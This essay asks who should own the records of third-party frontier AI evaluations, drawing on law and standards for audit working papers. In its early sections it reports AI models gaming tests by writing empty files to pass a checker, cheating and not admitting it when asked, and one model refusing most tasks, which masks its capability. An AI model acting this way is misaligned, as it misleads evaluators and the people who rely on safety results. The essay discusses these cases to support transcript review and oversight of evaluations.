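# Who should own the record when an outside evaluator tests a frontier AI model? Lessons from the ownership of audit working papers

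## What is in an evaluation record, and why does it matter who owns it?

In a third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests a model built by another company (the developer). Frontier models are close to the best that exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The evaluator usually wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or carrying out AI research without human help, and whether the developer's claims about the model's safety are correct.

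Such a test leaves a record, and someone has to own it. Accountancy answered the same question long ago, in opposite ways for external and internal audits. An external accounting firm owns its working papers, which record the procedures it performed, the evidence it obtained and the conclusions it reached. This rule appears in *AU Section 339A* (1982), a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards for US public companies and inspects their auditors. The papers of an internal audit, which an organisation commissions to check its own operations, belong to that organisation, according to guidance from the profession's own body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (2009).

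AI evaluation has no settled rule of either kind. Standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are only starting to form, and when developers share non-public information, they usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

### Who takes part

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private organisations, including the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Evaluators usually have "black-box" access, which means they send prompts to the model through an interface and read its responses without seeing its internal workings.

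When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through its interface. It also supplied access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR supplied its own suite of software tasks.

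Besides these two parties, regulators, customers, insurers, investors and the public rely on the result, though they took no part in the evaluation. They normally see only a short report and a few numbers.

### What the record contains

Most of the record comes from the harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools and keeps a log of what happens. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides that log into inputs, execution and outputs.

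The inputs are everything the model was given before it acted: the task instructions, the rules, the list of tools, and any standing instructions from the evaluator or the developer. These come from different places, so reconstructing exactly what the model saw can take work. The test set consists of the evaluator's tasks and their answer keys, and the model should see only the tasks.

The execution produces most of the data in the record. A model working as an agent takes a step, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and takes another step, sometimes thousands of times. The transcript is the log of one such run, including the first instruction, the model's comments, its tool use, and the output of each tool. It can include the chain of thought only if the developer has granted access to it, and evaluators do not get full reasoning from every model. So the developer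 has some say over what the record can contain, regardless of who owns it.

The outputs are the model's final submission and the grading of it. Grading can go wrong too, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the submission. The record also includes metadata, such as timestamps, error codes and the amount of text the model processed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with contributors from government institutes and METR, distinguishes primary scores, which the test produced when it ran, from secondary scores, which analysts derive later from the logs.

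People write the rest of the record. Evaluators take notes on the transcripts they read, exchange letters with the developer about faults and access, circulate drafts with interim findings, and finally issue a report.

Both sides contribute to this record. The evaluator writes the tasks, answer keys and notes, while the developer's model produces the answers and reasoning, and some of the background papers may be the developer's secrets. A leak could harm either side. It could expose the developer's trade secrets, or it could let the evaluator's private tasks reach future models, whose scores on those tasks would then mean little.

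### Two hundred runs

Suppose an evaluator runs each of its 40 private tasks five times on an unreleased model. The harness marks 90 of the 200 runs as successes, so the headline score is 45%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards before release if the model scores 40% or higher.

Real thresholds are seldom a single percentage, but they help determine which safeguards a company applies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, with corresponding safeguards. It places none of them at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

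Someone at the evaluator then reads the transcripts. In 30 of the 90 successful runs, the model never did the task. It had found that the scoring program checked only whether a results file existed, so it wrote an empty file with the right name. Without those 30 runs, 60 sound successes remain, or 30% of all runs, which moves the model from above the line to below it.

A reader cannot tell which figure is right from the score sheet, which contains 90 entries marked "pass" either way, or from the final report, which repeats whichever figure its author believed. The reader needs the transcript of each disputed run, the scoring program, and the instructions the model received, which may have forbidden the shortcut.

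The 40% threshold is 80 successes in 200 runs, so the headline result of 90 clears it by ten. If the evaluator is right about only 11 of the 30 tainted runs and counts them as failures, the score falls to 79 out of 200, or 39.5%. Another evaluator might exclude tainted runs instead of counting them as failures. Excluding all 30 gives 60 out of 170, about 35%, and under this method it takes 17 bad runs, not 11, to bring the score below the threshold. The argument about the model's safety therefore depends on what happened in a dozen or so particular runs.

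The correction helps the developer, which can now release the model without the extra safeguards. An outsider who learned only that the score had dropped from 45% to 30% after the evaluator spoke with the developer would have good reason to be suspicious. They would need the transcripts to tell whether the correction was honest or a favour to the developer.

A new test with a repaired scoring program could not fully replace the original record. It would be good evidence about the model, provided the same version was still available, but it would not show what happened in the first 200 runs, and it would create a new record whose ownership would also have to be settled. Asking the model what happened would be a worse substitute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model studied tried to cheat some of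 the time, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The institute's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish any capability result.

METR ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it discarded them. The uncertainty range for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust, but a reader given only one of them could not have known that.

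### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

The hypothetical score was too high, but scores can also be too low. That mistake is more dangerous in a safety test because it makes a capable model look harmless.

The fullest public demonstration comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which published a study of its own test transcripts in October 2025. It had run nine models from two developers ten times each on 71 private cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag", in a sealed-off computer environment. It had a handful of tools, including one used only to submit guesses. By the usual measure, the results looked orderly, with newer models solving more tasks and the newest from each developer solving 55% of them at least once in ten tries.

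The researchers then examined the transcripts as well as the scores. They read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and searched for telltale phrases. For some tasks, they had another language model label each message, for instance as a refusal or a request for help.

The transcripts showed that one model, which the institute labelled B4, had not attempted much of the test. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were variants of an apology and a refusal. It mostly typed the refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These runs were scored as failures, the same as if the model had tried the tasks and failed. The institute concluded that it could not comment on B4's ability to solve tasks that B4 had not attempted.

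Other faults were less obvious. The developer's usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of the transcripts of another model, B5. Three models tended to give up partway, declaring the task impossible or giving instructions to a user who was not there. The same three used a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, although the setup required one nearly every time. Two models barely used reasoning, although the researchers had set it to a high level.

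The institute acknowledges that nobody repaired the faults and reran the tests, so it is unclear how many more tasks the models would have solved; B4 might have scored much higher. The automated labels were also only spot-checked. Kirgis and colleagues come closer to measuring this kind of error. They used logs to look for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. They scored 13 models, counting only tasks a model could be expected to get right five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, because those tasks had added almost nothing to it.

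None of this was expensive; the institute estimated that automatically labelling ten failed attempts from each model cost about £300. The work did require having the transcripts and being free to go back to them with a new question. The institute had both because it had written the tasks, run the tests and kept the files. It could also choose what to release. It published the findings without the models' names, and withheld the exact wording of its standing instructions in case publishing it spoiled later tests.

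### Five rights in one word

"Ownership" covers five separate things here, and different parties can hold them.

*Title* is legal property in the record. Whoever has it decides whatever no contract, statute or professional rule has already decided.

*Custody* is possession of the record, regardless of who owns it. Two parties can each have a copy. This happens easily when an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, because every prompt and answer passes through the developer's systems, though the answer keys and the evaluator's notes don't have to.

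*Access* is permission to read all or part of the record. A regulator or a second evaluator might have access to the 30 disputed transcripts without owning them or keeping a copy.

*Control over publication* is the power to decide what outsiders learn, and it can be separate from the other kinds of control. METR did its own analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol and reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions because of it. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

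The *duty to retain* is an obligation to keep the record unaltered for a set time. It burdens whoever has the files, but it benefits people who may need them later, often for reasons they cannot yet know. CAISI searched old logs that it had collected for other purposes and found that models had passed some tests without solving the intended task. If it had deleted the logs after scoring, those passes would still count as successes.

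The two audit rules separate these rights. The PCAOB standard makes the papers the auditor's property but limits what the auditor may do with them, because the auditor owes the client confidentiality. It covers safe custody and retention in a separate paragraph. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors guidance, the organisation owns the papers, but the internal auditors control who sees them, and senior management or lawyers must approve their release to most outsiders.

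So a contract that only names an owner doesn't settle who can publish the findings or how long the evaluator can keep its files. If the evaluator owns all 200 transcripts but the developer can veto publication, the evaluator can know that 30% is the sound figure while the public still believes 45%. If the evaluator can publish freely but must delete its files when the engagement ends, it can announce 30% but will have no records to support that figure if someone doubts it a year later.

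## Why do external accounting firms own their working papers?

The American rule in 1982 was that "working papers are the property of the auditor." The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national body of certified public accountants, wrote it, and the PCAOB, which Congress created twenty years later, publishes it as AU Section 339A. Because accountants made this rule about their own files, it matters whether anyone else agrees with it. Courts and state legislatures mostly do, though the courts had other reasons.

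### The rule in the auditing standards

An auditor who draws up a list of a company's slowest-paying customers owns that list, but may not show it to a competitor because of the duty of confidentiality in the 1982 standard. The working papers can be a useful reference for the client, but they are not part of its accounting records or a substitute for them, so the company must still keep proper books even if its auditor has copies.

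Working papers include audit programmes (the auditor's lists of planned tests), analyses, memoranda, letters confirming balances, and abstracts of the company's own documents. Much of what the auditor owns is therefore information about the client, some of it copied from the client's files.

A later version, the PCAOB's *AU Section 339*, kept the ownership rule. The board dropped it when it wrote its own standard, *AS 1215* (2004). When several commenters on the draft noted the omission, the board replied that assigning property rights would not have furthered the standard's purpose of improving the quality of audit documentation. It also left out the old statement on client confidentiality, explaining that it meant neither to create confidentiality rules nor to weaken existing ones. The standard for audits of US public companies has had no ownership rule since 2004, but the board did not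 give ownership to the client either.

The international rule had a similar history. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) addressed ownership in a paragraph of its *International Standard on Quality Control 1* (ISQC 1), which took effect in December 2009. Under that paragraph, engagement documentation is the firm's property unless law or regulation provides otherwise. The firm may choose to give the client extracts, provided that this does not undermine the validity of the work or, in an audit or other assurance engagement, the firm's independence. The paragraph is part of the standard's explanatory material, which does not in itself impose requirements.

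ISQM 1 has since replaced ISQC 1. In the British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISQM (UK) 1*, the guidance on engagement documentation covers assembling the file, keeping it safe and retaining it, but no longer includes the paragraph on ownership. The American counterpart, the AICPA's *SQMS 1*, covers the same three subjects and also omits ownership.

The 2026 text of the AICPA's ethics code still makes working papers the accountant's property. That code, state law, court decisions and the engagement contract are much more useful than the current auditing standards for determining who owns an American auditor's papers today.

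### State statutes

Some states have put the rule into legislation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 5037*, the working papers, schedules and memoranda that a licensed accountant makes while serving a client "shall be and remain the property of the licensee". The rule does not apply to reports that the accountant submits to the client, to records that form part of the client's own records, or where the two sides expressly agree on a different owner. Arizona's *Ownership and custody of working papers and records* has the same exceptions.

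A California accountant can't sell working papers as freely as other property. The client must consent to any sale, transfer or bequest of the papers, unless they go to a surviving or new partner or stockholder of the firm, or to a merged or successor firm.

The accountant must also give the client a copy of any working papers containing records that would ordinarily be part of the client's books, if the client can't get those records elsewhere. Under the California Board of Accountancy's *Retention of Client's Records*, accountants may not withhold a client's records over unpaid fees. Under Arkansas' *Code of Professional Conduct*, accountants have no duty to copy their own working papers for clients or anyone else unless the law requires it or the state board asks.

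When an accountant works for a firm, the firm normally controls the working papers, even against the person who signed the audit report. California's *Business and Professions Code section 5062.4* requires the firm to make the papers available to a former employee who signed the report if the state board is investigating the audit and asks the firm to do so. The former employee must return the papers when the board directs and keep no copies. The AICPA's code also forbids departing employees to take client files without the firm's permission.

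### Ipswich Mills v. Dillon (1927)

The American case began with a tax inspection. Ipswich Mills, a hosiery manufacturer, hired an accountant named Dillon in 1912 or 1913, and later the partnership he formed with his son. They did the company's annual audit, tax returns, cost accounting and statements for banks. From 1922 or 1923 they also represented it in a federal tax case. Their employment ended in December 1925.

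The next month, a federal revenue agent was examining the company's returns for 1922 to 1924. The company sent him to the Dillons to see their "work sheets", the pages containing their original calculations, including a revaluation of the company's plant. The Dillons refused to show him. The company then demanded all the papers belonging to it, received none, and sued.

At trial, the parties sorted the papers into six groups. The Dillons conceded Group A, which had come from the company, its selling agents or people associated with them. The other groups contained office copies of tax returns, correspondence, the plant revaluation, work sheets and the files of the tax case. The trial judge awarded the company everything except the tax-case files, in which he found that both sides had an interest. The Dillons could keep photostatic copies of the papers they gave up.

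In *Mills v. Dillon* (1927), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court awarded the company only the Group A papers. The Dillons were independent contractors "engaged in their own occupation", not the company's servants. The company had hired them to produce returns and reports, and the work sheets were merely a means of producing those documents. The contract did not require the Dillons to hand over the sheets. The trial judge had pointed out that the company paid for the work in full, but that did not change the result.

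The court compared the sheets to a painter's sketches for a portrait, a physician's examination notes and a lawyer's preliminary drafts. It knew of no decision giving such materials to the sitter, the patient or the client.

The court applied an older rule to letters, under which the recipient owns the paper. The Dillons therefore owned the original letters the company had sent them. They also owned the carbon copies of their replies. The company had once held many of the disputed papers and had given the Dillons receipts for them. This did not make the company the owner, because the court found that the Dillons had not intended to give up title.

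The company also had an interest in confidentiality, since the papers might contain important private information. The court accepted this but held that such an interest does not confer ownership. It left open the separate question of whether the company could stop the Dillons from publishing the information.

This reasoning does not depend on the special position of an auditor, and an engineer or a surveyor could have won on the same grounds. Many of the disputed papers concerned tax and the valuation of plant, and the judgment does not mention investors or anyone else who might rely on an independent opinion.

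### Chantrey Martin v. Martin (1953)

In the English case, the accountants argued that they did not own their papers. Chantrey Martin & Co., a firm of chartered accountants, sued a former senior audit clerk, also called Martin, for £93 13s. 4d., mostly salary it claimed because he had allegedly left without notice. He counterclaimed £130 for wrongful dismissal.

The clerk said he was auditing a client company's books when he found irregularities in the previous year's accounts, which the firm had already audited. He alleged that the accounts understated sales and profit in a way calculated to mislead shareholders and evade tax. He said the senior partner refused to correct them, and dismissed him when he would not finish the new accounts without the corrections. The firm denied both the irregularities and the dismissal.

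The clerk needed the working papers to support his story. The firm admitted that they were relevant but refused to produce them, arguing that they belonged to the client. The objection was serious because, under the court rules of the time, a party had to produce only documents that it had the sole legal right to deal with. A master, who handles procedural questions before trial, ordered the firm to produce them. A judge overturned that order, apparently relying on an earlier decision that an architect's plans belonged to the building owner who had paid for them.

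In *Chantrey Martin (A Firm) v. Martin* (1953), the Court of Appeal gave the clerk most of what he wanted. It followed two earlier cases, one about valuers who advised a county council and the other about quantity surveyors, in which the experts kept the papers they had prepared for their own work. The valuers' case was decided on the ground that the valuers were professionals serving a client, not agents acting for a principal. By the same reasoning, the accountants owned their working papers, the draft accounts, the final typed accounts in their files, the senior partner's notes and even the clerk's own draft tax computation.

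The client owned its private ledgers, which the clerk had not claimed. It also owned the correspondence with the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, because the accountants had acted as its agents when they negotiated its tax bill.

The Massachusetts court had decided the opposite about letters to the tax collector and let the Dillons keep their copies. The two courts agree about work sheets but not about letters an accountant writes on a client's behalf. Under the English approach, papers from one engagement can have different owners, depending on whether the accountant was exercising independent skill or standing in for the client.

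The firm also argued that producing the papers would breach its duty of confidence to the client. The court rejected this too, because confidentiality was not a sufficient reason to resist a court order unless legal professional privilege applied, and privilege was not at issue. The clerk and his solicitors still had to promise to use the papers only for the lawsuit.

Owning the working papers worked against the firm in this case. If the client had owned them, the clerk could not have obtained them from the accountants he accused.

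### What the client can demand

The courts sorted documents after a dispute had started, whereas the AICPA (2026) sorts them in advance, in the section of its Code of Professional Conduct on records requests. The code binds AICPA members. According to the VSCPA, Virginia's society of certified public accountants, it is also relevant to non-members in states whose accountancy boards have adopted it or have no rule of their own. The code protects both current and former clients.

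| Category | What it contains | What the client can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Client-provided records | Records belonging to the client that the client, or someone acting for it, gave the accountant | Access in a usable form, even if the client has not paid the charge for retrieving and copying them |
| Member-prepared records | Entries and supporting schedules that the accountant was not specifically hired to prepare, but without which the client's financial information is incomplete | Access once the related work product is complete and issued, unless the client owes fees for that product |
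| Work products | The deliverables in the engagement terms, such as a tax return | Delivery, unless the client owes fees for the product, it is incomplete, professional standards justify withholding it, or there is actual or threatened litigation over the work |
| Working papers | Everything else that exists solely for the engagement, such as audit programmes and sampling results | Nothing, unless a law, regulation or contract provides otherwise |

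Suppose an auditor tests 60 of a company's invoices and finds that the company counted $2 million of January's sales in December. Any invoices the company handed over are client-provided records. The correcting entry and the calculation behind it are member-prepared records, because the company's books are incomplete without them. The audit report is a work product. The sampling plan used to choose the 60 invoices and the auditor's notes on each one are working papers. The company can therefore obtain the correcting entry and the calculation, but it has no right to the sampling plan.

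Whether a document is a working paper depends more on the client's need for the information than on who wrote it. A schedule that the company's own staff draw up at the auditor's request is the auditor's working paper if it reflects the auditor's testing. The National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) gives the example of the data file behind a tax return. The file is generally a working paper because the client can normally get that information from its own books, while the return itself is a work product.

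An accountant who has to provide records should do so as soon as practicable, and within 45 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. The accountant may keep copies. Clients do not usually have a right to a second set, but the accountant should provide one, where practicable, if a natural disaster or an act of war destroys the first. An accountant who supplies a spreadsheet usually does not have to include the formulas, so the firm can generally keep its methods while the client gets the results it needs. There are exceptions, such as when the accountant used the formulas to create records that the client needs to complete its books.

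### Reasons for giving the papers to the auditor

One reason is that the auditor must answer for the audit opinion, and under the 1982 standard the working papers are its principal support. In explaining AS 1215, the PCAOB noted that missing documentation casts doubt on whether the auditor did the work at all. An auditor without documentation needs other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

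This is a strong argument for letting the auditor keep a complete copy, but a weaker one for giving the auditor ownership. The trial judge in the Ipswich Mills case would have given the company the originals and let the accountants keep photostats, which would have preserved the evidence for both. Ownership also protects the auditor from having to follow someone else's instructions about the papers. If the client owned them, it might demand every copy back, and the auditor would need a contract or a law to refuse.

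Independence is a second reason, and the conditions ISQC 1 set for sharing extracts with clients show this concern most clearly. A client that could demand the papers in the middle of an audit might learn which branches the auditor planned to visit, or how large an error the auditor would overlook, and adjust its books accordingly. An auditor who knew the client could read every note might also write more cautiously.

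However, an auditor's ownership of the working papers does not protect the public if the auditor wants to please the client. The clerk in the Chantrey Martin case alleged that the firm wanted to do this. If he was right, the firm had evidence of the irregularities in its own files and chose to ignore it. It took a court order to obtain the papers.

The auditor may also need the papers as a defence. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court gave this reason for letting the Dillons keep copies of the tax return, which they might need if anyone questioned the accuracy of their work. An AI evaluator accused of lowering a score from 45% to 30% as a favour to the developer would need its transcripts for the same purpose. But the papers can also expose careless work, so their owner sometimes has a motive to hide or destroy them.

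Both courts started from the ordinary arrangement in which a professional sells a result and keeps the notes, and neither considered independence in deciding who owned the papers. That arrangement is a matter of contract, so the parties can change it. The Massachusetts decision and the California and Arizona statutes all allow for an agreement that gives the client the papers. If the rule were meant to protect the auditor's independence, it would be odd to let a client override it with a clause in the engagement contract.

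The PCAOB's 2004 decision not to name an owner is further evidence that ownership matters less than the other rights. The board's task was to improve audits, and it did not think naming an owner would help. Congress had already directed it to make firms keep their papers for at least seven years, and it had the power to inspect the firms' work, so it was not relying on ownership to preserve the papers. Even before then, laws, regulations and audit contracts sometimes obliged auditors to give regulators access to papers the regulators did not own, as the PCAOB's *AU Section 9339A* acknowledges. Where no law secures retention and access, they depend much more on who owns the papers and on the terms of the contract.

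## What stops an auditor from misusing papers it owns?

A US accounting firm that audits public companies owns its working papers, but it can't throw them away whenever it likes, as the owner of a document usually can. It has to prepare them to a fixed standard, close the file by a deadline, keep it for seven years and open it to inspectors. Most of these duties date from 2002, after one of the world's largest accounting firms shredded its papers on a collapsing client.

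### Andersen and the Enron papers

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Texas energy company. In October 2001, as Enron's troubles became public, Andersen officials repeatedly told staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which required them to destroy many documents. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew at the time that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, was about to investigate and would want the papers. Staff kept shredding until November 9, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

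The policy called for one central file per audit, containing only the information that supported Andersen's work. It also forbade destroying documents once someone threatened litigation, so the firm's own rules should have stopped the shredding.

Prosecutors charged Andersen under a witness-tampering statute, which made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy documents wanted in an official proceeding. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. The judge had allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully, and had not required them to connect the destruction to any particular proceeding that the firm foresaw.

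The reversal did not clear Andersen. Legal experts told the New York Times that the Court had not settled whether the firm acted with criminal intent. The acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division defended the decision to prosecute in *Statement of Acting Assistant Attorney General John C. Richter* (2005). By then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

The Court also observed that businesses commonly have retention policies, partly to keep information from others, including the government. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* explains that a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy. That is reasonable for most companies, which would otherwise have to keep every email forever, but much less so for an auditor, whose files may be the only evidence of whether it did its job. Without a separate duty to keep the papers, a careful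 firm could regularly destroy the embarrassing ones long before anyone thought of investigating, whereas Andersen got into trouble because it did so late.

### The crimes Congress created

*Document Destruction after Enron*, a law journal article of May 2005, argues that generous loopholes in the older obstruction statutes had let many wrongdoers shred evidence without serious consequences, and that the Andersen case, the article's main example, prompted Congress to strengthen them. In July 2002, weeks after the verdict and without waiting for the appeal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and added two offences to the federal criminal law in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code.

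Section 1519 applies to everyone, not only accountants. Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record, intending to impede a federal investigation, faces up to 20 years in prison, and so does a manager who orders it. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" one.

Section 1520 is narrower but limits an auditor's ownership rights more. It requires accountants who audit companies with publicly traded securities to keep their working papers for five years from the end of the fiscal period in which they finished the audit. An accountant who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accountant wanted to obstruct anyone.

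The same section required the SEC to write more detailed rules and set the same penalty for breaking them. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) lengthened the period to seven years from the end of the audit. Congress had separately told the PCAOB to require seven years, and the SEC thought two different periods would only cause confusion. Some commenters complained that the extra years would raise costs without a matching benefit, but the SEC replied that most firms would keep everything for the longer period anyway. The rule, *Retention of audit and review records* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), still requires seven years.

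The SEC's rule requires firms to keep more than their working papers. They must also keep emails, letters and memos that they create, send or receive in connection with an audit, if these contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. But firms don't have to copy everything they look at. If an auditor examines a database at the client's office without copying it, the firm has to keep the auditor's notes but not the database.

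The hardest part of the rule to draft concerned evidence that the auditor had got something wrong. The SEC first proposed that firms keep any material that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. Accounting firms objected that this could include every typing error and passing disagreement, and one commenter feared it would discourage auditors from asking legitimate questions. NASBA supported the proposal because lawyers for state accountancy boards often complained that they received only the documents that supported the final report.

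The SEC dropped the phrase but kept most of the idea. Auditors must keep information on a significant matter even if it is inconsistent with their conclusions, and they must keep records of how they resolved differences in professional judgment. For example, if a specialist at a firm's national office writes a memo criticising a client's accounting, the firm has to keep the memo even if the partner in charge of the audit disagrees with it. Under Andersen's policy, it was not clear that such a memo belonged in the central file.

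### What AS 1215 requires

The SEC's rule covers only documents that already exist, so an auditor could comply with it by writing very little down. The PCAOB closed this gap in 2004 with AS 1215, which requires auditors to create a record as well as keep it.

Under the PCAOB's standard, the file must show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. It must also be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement can understand the work and its results.

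The board adapted that test from government auditing, where reviewers had long had to judge audits they took no part in. Some commenters wanted the imaginary reader to have the experience of a partner in charge of an audit, which would have let firms leave more unexplained. The board chose a less experienced reader, one who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues relevant to it.

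Under this test, an auditor who checks a sample of invoices has to record enough for someone else to find the same ones. It can list their numbers or describe how it chose them, such as starting at invoice 452 and taking every 40th one after that.

An evaluator would need similar detail to justify lowering the score in the 200-run example. The file would have to show which runs the evaluator reclassified, who read their transcripts and who approved the change, so a note that reads "score corrected after review" would not be enough.

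Like the SEC's rule, AS 1215 requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions. The file should also include disagreements within the audit team, and any member who still disagrees at the end should document that. So if one of the evaluator's staff wanted to exclude the disputed runs and the others wanted to count them as failures, the file should include both positions and the reason for the final choice.

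As an exception, the auditor need not keep information that only appeared contradictory because it was wrong or incomplete, once better information has resolved the matter. This spares firms from storing every false start, but the auditor decides what counts as one, and an outsider can't easily check that decision after the paper is gone.

Missing documentation counts against the auditor. The PCAOB originally wanted to copy a California law that presumes undocumented work was never done unless the auditor proves otherwise. Commenters worried that courts elsewhere would treat this as a rule of evidence. The board removed the presumption but made documentation an unconditional duty, so an auditor who did the work and failed to record it has still broken the standard.

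#### Closing the file

An auditor must finish its procedures, gather its evidence and complete its reviews before it releases its report. It then has a short time to assemble the final file. That period ends on the lock date, which the standard calls the "documentation completion date". The auditor can discard most superseded drafts and duplicates until that date, but can delete nothing afterwards.

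The PCAOB's amendments shortened this period from 45 days to 14, according to the SEC's 2024 release on them. The PCAOB says the new limit applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, for firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024. For all other firms, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For clients that use the calendar year, the larger firms therefore first had to meet the new deadline in early 2026, when they reported on 2025, and the smaller firms will first have to meet it in early 2027.

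A larger firm that releases its report on March 2 now has to lock the file by March 16 instead of April 16. The PCAOB wanted to reduce the opportunity for improper alterations and let its inspectors start sooner, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*. Board member Christina Ho pointed out that electronic working papers take less time to assemble than paper ones.

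The auditor can add to a locked file but cannot remove the original papers, and each addition must show who made it, when and why. The PCAOB expects late additions to be worse evidence than notes made at the time, because memories fade and staff leave. Readers can use the dates to give late additions less weight.

After the lock date, anyone who wants to improve the file, perhaps after hearing that the client is in trouble, must either label the change honestly or falsify a record. The lock date does not stop an auditor from writing misleading papers before then, or from tidying them during the 14 days.

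The seven-year retention period normally starts when the auditor lets the company use its report. If the auditor never issues a report, the period starts when it has substantially finished its fieldwork. If it can't complete the engagement, the period starts on the day the work stops, so an auditor can't get rid of awkward evidence by abandoning the audit.

### Why auditors' papers have no shield against a tax summons

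A well-kept file does the public little good if the auditor or its client can refuse to show it to anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a refusal in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984).

The accounting firm Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. In 1975, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began a routine check of Amerada's taxes for 1972 to 1974. The IRS found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It then issued a summons for all of Arthur Young's files on Amerada. Amerada told the firm not to comply.

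The most sensitive files were the "tax accrual workpapers". A company sets money aside in case it owes more tax than it has declared, and its auditor has to judge whether it has set aside enough. To do this, the auditor estimates how much each of the company's doubtful tax positions might cost if the IRS challenged it. The papers are therefore close to a list of the weak points in the company's tax return.

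The trial court ordered Arthur Young to give the IRS its working papers. The appeals court disagreed and created a new immunity for such papers. It feared that companies would stop being frank with their auditors if the IRS could read the auditors' notes, and that worse audits would then hurt investors.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this immunity. Congress had given the IRS a broad power to summon relevant records, and the Court saw no sign that Congress wanted an exception for auditors. Federal law also recognised no confidential accountant-client privilege.

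Arthur Young's side compared auditors with lawyers, whose preparatory papers have some protection. The Court replied that the two have different jobs. A lawyer is the client's advocate and must present the client's case in the best light, whereas an independent auditor certifies accounts that other people rely on. The auditor owes its "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public, which the Court called a "public watchdog" function. The Court reasoned that hiding the auditor's interpretations of the accounts would ignore the reason for having an independent auditor.

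This reasoning helps explain why an auditor's ownership of its papers is so limited. The Massachusetts court in the Ipswich Mills case had treated accountants like painters or physicians, who sell a result and keep their notes. Under that view, it's hard to see why outsiders should have any claim on the notes. But if the auditor works partly for the public, its independence justifies keeping the papers out of the client's control, but doesn't justify withholding them from a public authority with a lawful need for them.

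The Court's answer to the worry about frankness is less convincing. It argued that an auditor who can't get enough information must refuse to give a clean opinion, and that responsible managers would not risk this just to conceal a doubtful tax position. That assumes the auditor will stand up to its client, but Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the company collapsed.

The judgment concerned a tax summons backed by a broad statute, and gave ordinary investors no general right to read auditors' papers. The Court noted that the SEC, or a private plaintiff suing over securities, could also have obtained the papers. But the tax authority, the SEC and a private plaintiff would each seek them for a particular investigation or lawsuit, which starts only after somebody suspects a problem.

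### Inspections without suspicion

The PCAOB inspects audit firms even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm has to register with the board before it can audit US public companies, and registered firms are subject to inspection. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff.

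The PCAOB said in 2004 that meaningful inspections would be difficult or impossible without adequate papers, and it borrowed the experienced-auditor test for AS 1215 so that an inspector could follow the work. Inspections also give firms a reason to take the standard seriously in audits that never lead to a scandal or a lawsuit.

The board's inspectors can read the papers, which the Act keeps confidential, without owning them. The board publishes a report on each firm describing the deficiencies it found, but under the Act it omits criticisms of the firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

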